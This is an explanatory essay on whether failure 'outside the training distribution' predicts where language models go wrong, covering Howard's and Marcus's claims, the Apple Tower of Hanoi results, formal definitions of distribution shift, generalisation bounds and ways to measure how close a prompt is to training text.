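# Whether "inside the training distribution" predicts where language models fail

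## The claim that models fail outside their training data, and the objection to it

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, compute how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Frequent users often say that a model does well on inputs like those it learned from, "inside its training distribution", and badly on everything else. If this rule is true and usable, users could know in advance which answers to distrust, but critics doubt that it can be used to predict anything.

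### How a language model learns

Developers train a model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Anthropic's account of the "persona selection model" gives the usual description: the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, and learns to predict what comes next. Mechanically, the model is a very long list of adjustable numbers. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts these numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability.

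In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (2026), an interview with Tim Scarfe for the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Jeremy Howard describes building ULMFiT, one of the first models of this kind. He trained a network overnight, on a single gaming graphics card, to predict the next word of Wikipedia. He then trained it for about an hour on film reviews, and for a few minutes more on sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It beat specialised systems that other people had written doctorates on. Howard thinks there are things models cannot do, but he does not think of them as lookup tables. His explanation for the result was that good prediction requires more than word statistics. For example, to continue a sentence about a bill that the US president vetoed in 1956, it helps to have encoded who the president was, that there are presidents, and that there are groups of people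 with leaders.

Post-training is any further training of a pretrained model. Developers use demonstrations of good answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards. Training with rewards is called reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, come from reinforcement learning.

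A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still pick up a task from its context, the text it receives at the time of use. For example, a user can paste in the rules of a card game invented that morning and ask for a legal move. The game was not in the training data, but its rules are in the context, which makes it hard to draw a simple line between inside and outside the training distribution.

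### What a distribution is

A distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Suppose a programmer wants to teach a small network to add. She writes a script that picks two whole numbers from 1 to 99, every number equally likely, and prints them with their sum. The training distribution gives each of the 99 × 99 = 9,801 possible questions (counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately) a probability of 1/9,801. She runs the script 1,000 times and trains the network on the output.

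She asks the network for 37 + 45. This question probably wasn't among the thousand (the chance is about nine in ten), but it is in-distribution because the script could have produced it. The question 512 + 300 is out-of-distribution because it has zero probability under the script. Statisticians call the set of questions with nonzero probability the support of the distribution. If the script had picked small numbers far more often than large ones, 98 + 97 would still be in the support, but in a region of low density, where training examples are scarce.

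So "outside the training data" and "outside the training distribution" mean different things, and in this example most of what is outside the data is inside the distribution. Howard uses the two phrases interchangeably, as most people do in conversation. The distribution is also easier to identify in this example than it is for language, because the programmer can read the probabilities in the script. No script generated the text of the internet, and part of the dispute is what "the training distribution" refers to for a language model.

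### Two versions of the claim

Howard made his claim in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* when answering a question about creativity. He said that one kind of creativity combines remembered things in interesting ways, and that models are quite good at it. Another kind involves moving outside the training distribution, and his answer on whether models can extrapolate there was "No, they can't." But he added that the distribution is so big, and there are so many ways to interpolate within it (to fill in between known points), that nobody yet knows what the limits are. He counts some impressive work as interpolation, including a C compiler that Claude wrote and newly solved mathematical problems of the kind Paul Erdős posed.

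Howard's evidence comes from his own research and development work, which often involves things nobody has done before. Several times a day, he sees a model go from very clever to "worse than stupid", with no grasp of the most basic premises. He then thinks that he has fallen outside the training distribution and the model has "gone dumb", and he sees no point in continuing the conversation.

He also offers a reason for this, by analogy with fitting a curve to points on a graph. The curve fits well where there are data but diverges wildly beyond them. For example, a sine wave that swings between −1 and 1 has heights of 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0 at five evenly spaced points across one full cycle. If t counts half-cycles, the simplest polynomial through those points is (8/3) · t(t − 1)(t − 2). Between t = 0 and t = 2, where the data lie, the polynomial stays within about 0.2 of the wave. At t = 3 and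 t = 4 the wave is back at 0, but the polynomial has reached 16 and 64 respectively.

The analogy shows that a learner can be right everywhere it has data and absurdly wrong a short way beyond, but not that every learner must be. Given the same five points, a method that favors simple waves over polynomials will draw the correct curve at any distance from the data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to select one function over others that fit the same data equally well, and the polynomial's error at t = 3 comes from its bias as much as from the missing data. Howard's conclusion therefore needs a further premise about which functions large neural networks favor, and the analogy does not supply one. He partly concedes this when he says that such a model can go outside its distribution but "it won't do it well".

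The older version of the claim comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. As he restates it in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, neural networks of various kinds can generalize within the distribution of their training data, but their generalizations tend to break down outside it. He dates the argument to his 1998 paper on multilayer perceptrons, small predecessors of today's models, which failed out-of-distribution on simple arithmetic and sentence prediction. In a 1999 experiment, he found that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. Marcus calls the failure to generalize outside the training distribution the most important weakness of language models.

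"Tend to break down" is a weaker claim than "can't", and easier to defend, since a few successes outside the distribution would not refute it. It also has better support from experiments on small networks, where researchers can choose the training examples and so say exactly what lies outside them. Almost nobody can do that for a commercial model. This makes it difficult to apply the 1998 result to Claude or ChatGPT, because "outside" no longer has the definite meaning it had in the early experiments.

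Howard says models cannot extrapolate, but *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) argues that they solve tasks by extrapolating from priors (expectations absorbed from the training data), with the context directing them. The paper presents this as a deliberate middle position on what models can do. The disagreement may be partly over what "extrapolate" means, but it is hard to say how much while neither side has a way to measure distance from the training data.

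### The objection

In an online discussion of the interview, one reader shared some of Howard's disappointment with current models but objected to his explanation. The objection raises two problems with the explanation, and fixing one would not fix the other.

The first part concerns what counts as inside the training distribution. The training text contains plenty of rental contracts and plenty of lullabies, but quite possibly no rental contract in the form of a lullaby. Models handle requests for such combinations easily, so anyone who holds that models work only inside the distribution has to count recombination as inside, meaning cases where each part occurs in the training data but the whole does not. It is then unclear how abstract the parts may be. A new proof combines known definitions with known rules of inference, and a new program combines known instructions. At the limit, every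 text that anyone could write is a sequence of tokens that each appear many times in the training data. If any recombination counts as inside, the rule that models fail outside the distribution applies to no cases.

A defender can answer that only some recombinations count as inside the training distribution, such as those with few parts or those whose parts combine in a way the training data illustrate. This is a good answer once someone specifies which recombinations count. Until then, "outside" can mean anything from a slightly reworded question to all of undiscovered science, and two people who agree that models fail there may mean entirely different things.

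The second part concerns when the label goes on. Suppose a model fails and its user concludes that the input lay outside the training distribution. This is post hoc attribution, an explanation that arrives after the failure and rests on it. Write F for "the model failed" and O for "the input lay outside". The rule asserts that F is much more likely when O holds than when it does not. If the only way to decide whether O holds is to look at F, the rule comes out true of every system whatever, including one that answers by tossing a coin. On this view the phrase explains nothing unless someone can predict the failures, and the reader doubted that anyone could. (The same reader preferred a different forecast, that models fail mostly for want of context.)

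Howard largely avoids the bare version because he has a reason for the label that does not depend on the model's answer, which is that he is working on something new. But he does not count the model's successes on new work. Somebody who spends all day at the edge of a field must also ask a model many novel questions and get sensible replies, and people have no reason to mention the training distribution when that happens. Without a count of those replies, we can't tell whether the model fails because the work is new, or whether it fails now and then and Howard is nearly always doing new things.

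Even a vague description can describe something real, and many experienced users report the same abrupt drop from competence to nonsense. Those reports could be accurate even if the objection is right, because the objection is about whether "outside the training distribution" explains the drop.

### A case of post hoc attribution: "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. They were wary of ordinary mathematics benchmarks because the questions may have leaked into the training data. They were particularly concerned that models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants had done better in 2025.

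Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 127 for seven and 255 for eight. Checker Jumping, with 2n checkers in a row, takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacked blocks. The prompt included the rules, so in principle a model needed no other information. They took 25 samples per model for each puzzle instance, allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked the moves with a simulator.

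They found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds' accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. All the models date from early 2025 or before and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the argument over what the scores meant is still instructive.

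Marcus read the puzzle results from Shojaee and colleagues at Apple as support for the training distribution argument, writing that even the newest reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably". In Apple's charts, Claude solved the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc version almost never. However, Shojaee and colleagues varied puzzle size but did not measure how often Towers of Hanoi of any size occur in the models' training text, and the scores do not show that a boundary of the distribution runs between seven discs and eight.

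Marcus gives a reason to doubt that the training distribution predicted this failure. He finds the failure on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi more embarrassing because code that solves the puzzle is freely available on the Web. If having the algorithm in the training data puts a task inside the distribution, then the eight-disc puzzle is as far inside as the three-disc one, and the models failed inside the distribution. If being inside requires a written-out list of all 255 moves, the eight-disc puzzle may well be outside. But the seven-disc puzzle would then need a list of its 127 moves in the training data to count as inside, and nobody checked for one. The two readings predict opposite results, and the choice between them was made only after the result was known.

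Successes can be explained away too. Two readers replied under Marcus's post that other models had solved eight or nine discs for them. These were single informal trials and carry little weight, but one of the two also wondered whether OpenAI had tweaked its model to make it work. It may have, but no result can count against the theory if every failure is attributed to a task being outside the training data and every success to the task having since been added.

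Other explanations for the collapse don't involve training data. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgments credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributes the collapse to the evaluation. Part of its argument concerns output limits. The models had to print every move, and they showed some awareness of how much they could print. The arithmetic supports this argument only for large puzzles. At roughly ten tokens per move, thirteen discs need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the allowance, but Claude also failed at eight discs, which need only about 2,600.

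The reply also points out that some of the puzzles have no solution. For four or more pairs, River Crossing used a boat that holds three, which cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules. A score of zero on those instances therefore doesn't measure the solver's ability. This is a serious flaw in one of the four puzzles, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

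Small errors adding up over a longer solution do not by themselves explain Claude's drop between seven discs and eight. If a model makes each move correctly with the same probability p, it completes m moves with probability pᵐ. A success rate of 80% over the 127 moves needed for seven discs implies a p of about 0.998, which gives about 64% over the 255 moves needed for eight. Claude's score at eight discs was close to zero, so something else happened. The model may have stopped writing out moves or lost track over a long output. The training data may also have played a part, and no one ruled that out. Mirzadeh told Marcus that giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, which suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out the steps rather than in never having met them.

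Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, which suggests another explanation for the models' failures. He replies that computers exist to do such things reliably. That is a reasonable enough standard for machines, but it is a weak defence of the distribution argument, because if people and models fail at the same size, the size of the puzzle may be enough to explain the failures.

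### Three tests

A version of the claim that gets past the objection, and past the muddle over the Apple results, has to meet three conditions.

1. **Someone can compute the criterion without seeing the model's answer.** It may use the prompt, the training text, or a substitute for the training text where the developer keeps the real one secret. This is what makes an advance prediction possible, a statement of where a model will fail that its maker fixes before the answers come in. Howard's sense that he is doing something new could qualify if he wrote it down before reading each reply.

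2. **The criterion forbids some outcome.** There must be a result that would count against it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* is an example of how hard this is to keep to. Its author puts a set of failures down to an inability to generalize beyond what is close to training, and adds that a later model's success on every one of those tasks would not shift that view at all. The thought is presumably that developers could easily teach a model those particular tasks, as the author remarks. That may be right, but then the listed tasks cannot test the view, and it needs fresh ones on which success would be awkward for it.

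3. **The criterion predicts better than a simple measure of difficulty.** Unusual problems are often long or intricate as well, and hard for everybody. The AIME comparison is suggestive because human scores served as a check: the 2025 questions were newer and, for people, apparently easier, and models still did worse on them.

The last condition requires a common score. Many researchers use AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On results like Apple's for the Tower of Hanoi, ranking puzzles by number of discs alone would score close to 1. A measure of how rare each puzzle is in the training text might do equally well, since large puzzles are probably rare, but it would add nothing to the disc count. To find out whether rarity matters, researchers have to compare tasks of equal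 difficulty that differ in how often they appear in the training text.

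## What "the training distribution" can mean for a language model

Comparing tasks by how often they occur in training requires a definition of both "training" and "occurrence". The programmer's script defined both for the adding network, but neither has a settled definition for a commercial language model, where "the training distribution" could plausibly mean at least four things. To see how these meanings differ, suppose a user asks a model to multiply 48,217 by 90,356 and write out the answer in Welsh words.

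### Corpus, process, mixture and tasks

In the narrowest sense, the training distribution is the corpus, the actual files the developer trained on. Its boundary is sharp, since anyone who has the files can search them. The Welsh request is almost certainly not there, but neither is most of what people type. If only ten continuations make sense at each step of a 20-token sentence, there are 10²⁰ sensible sentences, while a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most about 10¹³ strings of that length. If the training distribution is just the corpus, models regularly handle inputs outside it, and the claim that they fail there is false.

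More loosely, the training distribution can mean the process that produced the corpus, in which people write, websites publish, crawlers collect, and the developer filters. The corpus is then one sample, and anything the process could as easily have produced counts as inside, including a letter that somebody writes tomorrow. This is the closest match to the adding script, but the boundary depends on how one describes the process. If the description covers anything people might write, it includes the Welsh multiplication, which a teacher in Cardiff might well put on a worksheet, and also a correct proof of an open conjecture, which someone may eventually write.

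Both readings leave out post-training. A third reading includes it by taking a weighted mixture of the distributions from all training stages. Something rare on the internet can be common in this mixture, for example if the developer generated a million multiplication problems for reinforcement learning. The weights are hard to set, because a thousand tokens of post-training may change a model's behavior far more than a thousand tokens of web text. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the attempts it learns from, so the distribution changes as the model does. Developers publish little about these stages, so an outsider usually can't check whether the Welsh request is inside the distribution.

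The last candidate is a set of tasks instead of texts. A request is inside if the model was trained on that task, whatever the particular numbers or names. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) discusses a formal model of this kind, taken from earlier work by Xie and colleagues. Each training document is generated by picking a hidden concept at random, then picking a document at random according to that concept. The probability of a document is the sum, over all concepts, of p(concept) × p(document given that concept). A prompt made of several worked examples strung together may be outside the distribution of texts because it resembles no training document, yet inside the set of tasks because the concept behind it was common in training.

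If the training distribution is defined by tasks, whether a request falls inside it depends on how finely the tasks are divided. The Welsh request is inside if the task is "multiplication" and probably outside if it is "five-digit multiplication with the answer in Welsh". The training data doesn't determine which description is right. This is the same problem as deciding how abstract the parts of a recombination may be.

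Whether a request is inside the training distribution can also change from one version of a model to the next, so a prediction has to specify the version. Suppose users discover that a model can't multiply in Welsh, and the developer adds ten thousand worked examples to the next training run. The request is now inside the distribution on most of these readings. If the new model succeeds, that is decent evidence that coverage mattered for this task. It is poor evidence about uncovered tasks in general, because developers choose what to add by looking at what failed, and so overlook missing tasks that the model handles well.

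### What text would lie outside?

An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs has no correct answer available when shown a fox. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the fox, because every prompt consists of tokens it has seen. An unseen string of tokens is not equivalent either, because a model can answer a question that no training document contained. If a user tells a model that a vorrick is a hollow, humming object made of wet felt, about the size of a shoebox, and asks what happens when somebody sits on one, the model will reply that the vorrick squashes and the person gets wet.

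Some strings seem to fall outside the training distribution by any definition, such as one word repeated two thousand times, or the gibberish that attackers' programs find by searching for inputs that break a model. But Howard and Marcus's claim is about well-formed requests in ordinary language, and it is much harder to name an out-of-distribution example of those without first looking at how the model did. Defining an out-of-distribution request as one that is unusual in a way that causes the model to fail would be post hoc attribution again.

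### Whether there is a distribution at all

Treating the corpus as a sample from some process assumes that the text came from a probability distribution. Raginsky and Recht (2026), two specialists in learning theory, object to that assumption in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*. Standard theory treats training and test examples as independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution, but they point out that nobody can verify this "even in principle", because some distribution could have produced whatever data we observe. They also complain that people use "out-of-distribution" to explain opposite results, saying that a model overfitted or needs more scale when it does badly on new data, and that it is capable of "transfer learning" when it does well. The reader of Howard's interview raised a similar objection.

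Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, go further and argue that true data-generating distributions do not exist. The idealization is useful for gambling devices, which are built to be random, but they think it can mislead elsewhere and that it hides choices people made about the data. They prefer to talk about finite populations. A later version of the paper, *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, adds that talking as if true distributions exist does harm in social settings.

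If they are right, the claim about language models can still be restated, because one can count how often something occurs in a finite body of text or measure how similar a prompt is to it. But there would be no hidden fact about whether the Welsh request was "really" inside the distribution. Anyone who calls a request "inside" has to choose a collection of text and a measure of similarity, and say what they are.

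### Kinds of shift

Formal definitions usually take two distributions as given, one for training and one for use, and compare them. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call test data in-distribution if every pair of an input x and its correct answer y has the same probability under both distributions, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

In covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer to each one, p(y given x), stays the same. The survey's example is a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. For the adding network, a test full of questions like 512 + 300 is covariate shift.

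In concept shift, p(y given x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States. An election can cause concept shift for a language model. People ask who the mayor is in the same words before and after the vote, but a model trained before the vote will name the old mayor. Measuring the prompt alone cannot detect this change, so a rule that flags unusual inputs misses these errors.

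Tamang and colleagues also write that a model trained in the usual way will perform poorly out-of-distribution, which doesn't follow from their definition. If an examiner only asks the adding network for sums of numbers below ten, the test distribution differs from the training distribution, but the network may well score higher than before. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize the definition by difference and separate four types of data called out-of-distribution: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that researchers who make progress on one type believe they have made progress on all four. The definition also fits everyday use poorly, because it compares two whole distributions, whereas a user has a single prompt. The question 3 + 5 could come from either the old distribution or the new one, and a user can't tell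 which from the question alone.

Support and density both apply to single inputs, but support is nearly useless for language. If anything could appear on a web page, every string has some probability, and nothing is outside the support. Density fits better with failures on rare inputs. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of tests for distribution shift, gives an example from satellite images. A classifier trained on images from several regions of the world correctly labeled land use in 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. The African images may have been in the support but in a region of low density, which could explain the lower accuracy. They may also have been harder to classify, and we can't separate these explanations using the two percentages alone.

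A text's probability falls with its length, because each added token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A page of plain prose is therefore far less probable than three words of nonsense. A score that uses density to measure how close a prompt is to the training text has to correct for length.

### Interpolation and the convex hull

Howard's version of the claim relies on interpolation, which has an exact definition in geometry. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

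*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that when each example consists of many numbers, new examples almost never count as inside by this definition. Given 999 random points on a line, one more point from the same distribution has a 99.8% chance of falling within their range. A small color image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If these were independent, the chance that a new image stays within the range on every one would be 0.998 to the power 3,072, or about 0.2%. Even then, the image could be outside the hull, which fills only part of the box formed by those ranges.

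The cited theorem concerns points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely lies outside the convex hull of the training points unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that threshold is about eleven trillion points.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, and examined the 512 numbers it uses internally to represent an image. When they kept ten of these numbers at random, 90% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They conclude that successful models extrapolate nearly all the time, so extrapolation in this sense does not indicate failure.

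Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the same test images can be inside or outside the hull depending on the space used to represent them. He compressed the activity in a network's last hidden layer and found that it varies along only a few dimensions, fewer in better models. Most test points lie inside the hull in that compressed space. But he also found that hull membership did not seem to be the relevant criterion, and Balestriero and colleagues agree with him on that.

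Neither unlimited recombination nor the convex hull of the training data separates language models' successes from their failures. If unlimited recombination counts as inside the distribution, nothing is outside it. The hull has the opposite problem. Because a large model represents each token with thousands of numbers, practically everything falls outside the hull, including the C compiler that Howard counts as interpolation.

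### What theory guarantees under a shift

Another approach asks how much error a given amount of shift can cause. Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues gave the best-known answer in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), for tasks with yes-or-no answers. Write S for the training distribution, T for the distribution in use, and h for the function the model has learned. Then:

error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + ½d + λ

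The error of h on S is the ordinary test error on data like the training data. The term ½d measures how far apart S and T are, using the class of functions that the learner could have chosen. Any two functions in the class disagree at some rate on S and at some rate on T, and ½d is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs. The term λ is the smallest combined error on S and T that any function in the class achieves. Concept shift makes λ large because no function can give two different answers to the same question.

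The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the function that achieves λ.

1. Wherever h is wrong on T, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the error of h on T is at most the error of h* on T plus their rate of disagreement on T.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree on T at most ½d more often than on S.
3. Wherever they disagree on S, at least one of them is wrong. So their disagreement on S is at most the error of h on S plus the error of h* on S.

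Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making λ.

Suppose the error on S is 2%, ½d is 0.30 and λ is 1%. The error on T is then at most 33%, but it could be as low as zero. Because the inequality gives only an upper limit, a large distance allows for failure but doesn't predict it. A small distance is more informative because, if λ is also small, it guarantees that the model will do nearly as well on T as on S. The theory therefore supports the claim that models work inside the distribution, but doesn't establish whether they fail outside it.

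Even the useful half is hard to apply to a large language model. Computing d would require searching all pairs of functions that the model's billions of weights can express, and computing λ would require the correct answers on T.

Raginsky and Recht derive bounds of the same form without probabilities. They compare two finite sets of examples and show that the error on the new set is at most the error on the old set plus a measure of how dissimilar the sets are. One of their results shows what "dissimilar" has to mean. It concerns a learner that picks the function with the smallest norm (a measure of size) among all those that fit the data exactly. Under suitable conditions, the squared error on a single new example equals the product of two factors. The first is how much a function of fixed size can vary at the new input while still fitting the old data. The second is how much the function's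 squared norm must increase to fit the new example as well.

For example, consider a learner that models a shopping bill as the price per apple times the number of apples, plus the same for pears, and picks the smallest prices that fit its training data. Its only training example is a receipt for one apple at €1. It will price a thousand apples correctly at €1,000, however far that is from its training data, because all prices that fit the receipt give the same answer. It will price one apple and one pear at €1, because the receipt doesn't constrain the price of a pear and the smallest price is zero. If the bill is actually €3, the squared error is 4. The formula gives the same error, since the first factor is 1 and the squared size of the prices has to grow by 4, from 1² + 0² = 1 to 1² + 2² = 5.

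The nearby input was unsafe even though the distant one was safe, so distance in the raw data was the wrong measure. The right measure depended on the learner's assumptions about bills. The second factor also depends on the true price of a pear, which nobody can work out from the old receipts.

### Models that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 10 · max(0, x − 1) are equal for every x between 0 and 1, because the extra term in g is zero there. At x = 2, f gives 2 and g gives 12. If all the training and test data lie between 0 and 1, a learner can't determine from them which function is correct, however many examples it has.

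A class of functions that contains both also makes the bound above uninformative. If the pair is turned into a yes-or-no task by asking whether the result exceeds 5, the two functions agree everywhere between 0 and 1 but disagree at 2. ½d therefore reaches its maximum of 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%.

Whether the learner fails at x = 2 also depends on its inductive bias and on the true function. A simple network can build both f and g from units of the form a · max(0, wx + b), where training adjusts a, w and b. Suppose training also penalizes the sum of the squares of a and w. The function f needs one unit with a = w = 1, which gives a penalty of 2. The function g needs a second unit with a × w = 10, which adds at least 20, so this learner will learn f. If x is a parcel's weight in kilos and the carrier charges €1 per kilo up to one kilo and €11 per kilo beyond that, then g is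 correct, and the learner's prediction for a two-kilo parcel is €10 too low.

Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when no amount of data can single it out. Reizinger and colleagues argue that this holds for language models, and they show it with an artificial language. Strings in this language, such as ab and aaabbb, follow two rules: they have as many a's as b's, and all the a's come before the b's. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability under the training distribution and is outside the support in the strictest sense. A model can still satisfy the first rule by adding bb.

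They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings from this language and gave it such prompts, each eight symbols long. On average over 20 training runs, it completed 43.7% of them so that the numbers matched, while an untrained network completed none. They then trained two more models with an extra training signal, using helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts unseen text from its training distribution, but they differed widely in how often they kept to the first rule. Nobody could therefore have predicted from the test loss what a model would do outside the training distribution. The 43.7% success rate counts against Howard's "they can't", although it is not reliable performance.

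Real text is a less clear-cut case because almost any prompt has some small probability. Reizinger and colleagues extend the argument to this case by showing that a model can match the training distribution almost perfectly and still lack an important ability. They start with a distribution that can learn new tasks from examples in the prompt, and change its answers only after extremely rare prompts. The new distribution lacks this ability, yet the difference in average loss can be made as small as one likes. Suppose one prompt in a billion is of the affected kind, and a model gives the right continuation a probability of 0.1% when it should be nearly certain. This adds ln(1000)/10⁹ to the average loss per prompt, about seven billionths, which no developer would notice. So a model can fail on low-density prompts, as it can on distant ones, but low density doesn't predict that it will.

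It then takes experiments to find out what training does at x = 2, and the results can be surprisingly regular. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many image classifiers on pairs of datasets, one in-distribution and one shifted, including photographs of wildlife from new places. Accuracy on the shifted data followed a precise linear trend with accuracy on the original data, though the two were generally not equal. One can use such a line to predict a new classifier's accuracy on the shifted dataset, but not which pictures it will get wrong. Neither the test loss nor the bound requires a line like this, so the classifiers presumably share some bias that produces it. For language models, such biases are easiest to study in small networks whose training data researchers write themselves, for example by training on short sums and testing on longer ones.

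## Measuring how close a prompt is to the training text

Methods for measuring how close a prompt is to the training text vary in strictness. The strictest method searches the corpus for the prompt's own words. Looser methods use the probability the model assigns to the prompt, the prompt's distance from training texts with similar meanings, or the activity the prompt causes inside the model. None of these methods requires the model's answer, so all of them can be used to predict failures before the model responds. But a score that reliably identifies unusual prompts may still be poor at identifying the ones the model will get wrong.

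### Overlap in wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. An overlap test counts a text as inside the training data if it shares an n-gram of a chosen length with the corpus. The result depends heavily on that length. If tokens are whole words, any large corpus contains "write out the", so the request to multiply two numbers and write out the answer in Welsh is inside for n = 3, but it is almost certainly outside for n = 10. Developers use such tests to find benchmark questions that have leaked into the training data. OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3.

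A model can reproduce text that an overlap test places outside its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two experiments. In the first, the researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then searched for 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed about 152,000 such passages. The researchers deleted these passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them. When they also deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the share fell to about 1%.

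Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one. The passages that survived the stricter deletion were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. So the models weren't inventing anything, and the passages were outside the training data only under the test's literal definition.

For the second experiment, they chose texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent to be in the models' training data, including a blog post about a quantum chip. They created up to 2,000 garbled versions of each text, for example by replacing tokens with random ones or changing the case of letters. The garbling broke up every n-gram of the length being tested. After a little training on versions with about half the tokens replaced, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original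 word for word.

An exact overlap test misses a lot of material that the model has in effect seen. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) loosens the test by letting similar words match, and it finds leaked benchmark questions that an exact search misses. Neither version does much to predict wrong answers, because a shared n-gram shows only that some wording recurs. The phrase "what is the square root of", for example, appears before both easy and hard numbers.

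### Counting what came next

A corpus can also show which tokens followed a given piece of text. If "once upon a" occurs 1,000 times and "time" follows it 990 times, then "time" has an empirical probability of 0.99. In general, the empirical next-token distribution is

p(next token given context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared these counts with the predictions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public corpus called the Pile. The counts are a natural standard because a model that could represent any distribution would minimize its training loss by reproducing them exactly.

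Most long strings in a corpus occur only once, so Izzo sampled evenly across lengths and frequencies. He measured disagreement by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance was at most 0.0056 for 20% of the sample. The best matches were boilerplate, such as code templates and markup, while a long tail of contexts had distances close to 1.

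Much of this tail consists of contexts that occur once or twice in the corpus. For example, a context ending in "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once. The count gives all the probability to the one token that followed it, while the 12-billion-parameter model spreads its probability over many tokens. The model is surely the better predictor here, so a large distance from the training data doesn't indicate an error.

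Other large distances are harder to dismiss because they occur in contexts that are very common in the training data. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model matched the counts worst where many different continuations were possible. The rank correlation between the uncertainty in the counts and the mismatch was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same ranking of contexts on both measures.

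Izzo also compared models trained on the same corpus from different random starting points. The larger models differed less from each other than from the corpus counts, which suggests that they depart from the corpus more because of inductive bias than by chance. However, the method cannot be applied to contexts that never occur in the corpus, which rules out most prompts. It also measures only how well single tokens agree with the corpus, which is different from whether an answer is correct.

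### The model's own likelihood

The probability a model gives to any prompt can be computed without the corpus, which makes it a tempting substitute when the developer keeps the training data secret. The calculation multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn, so long prompts score lower than short ones.

Perplexity removes most of this effect of length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and can be read as the number of equally likely options at each step. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10 whether the prompt has 20 tokens or 200.

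A second problem is that the most probable text need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and ten tails. But about 17 trillion sequences have 90 heads and ten tails, and together they make up 13% of all outcomes. A run of 100 heads turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts, rarely enough to suggest a different coin.

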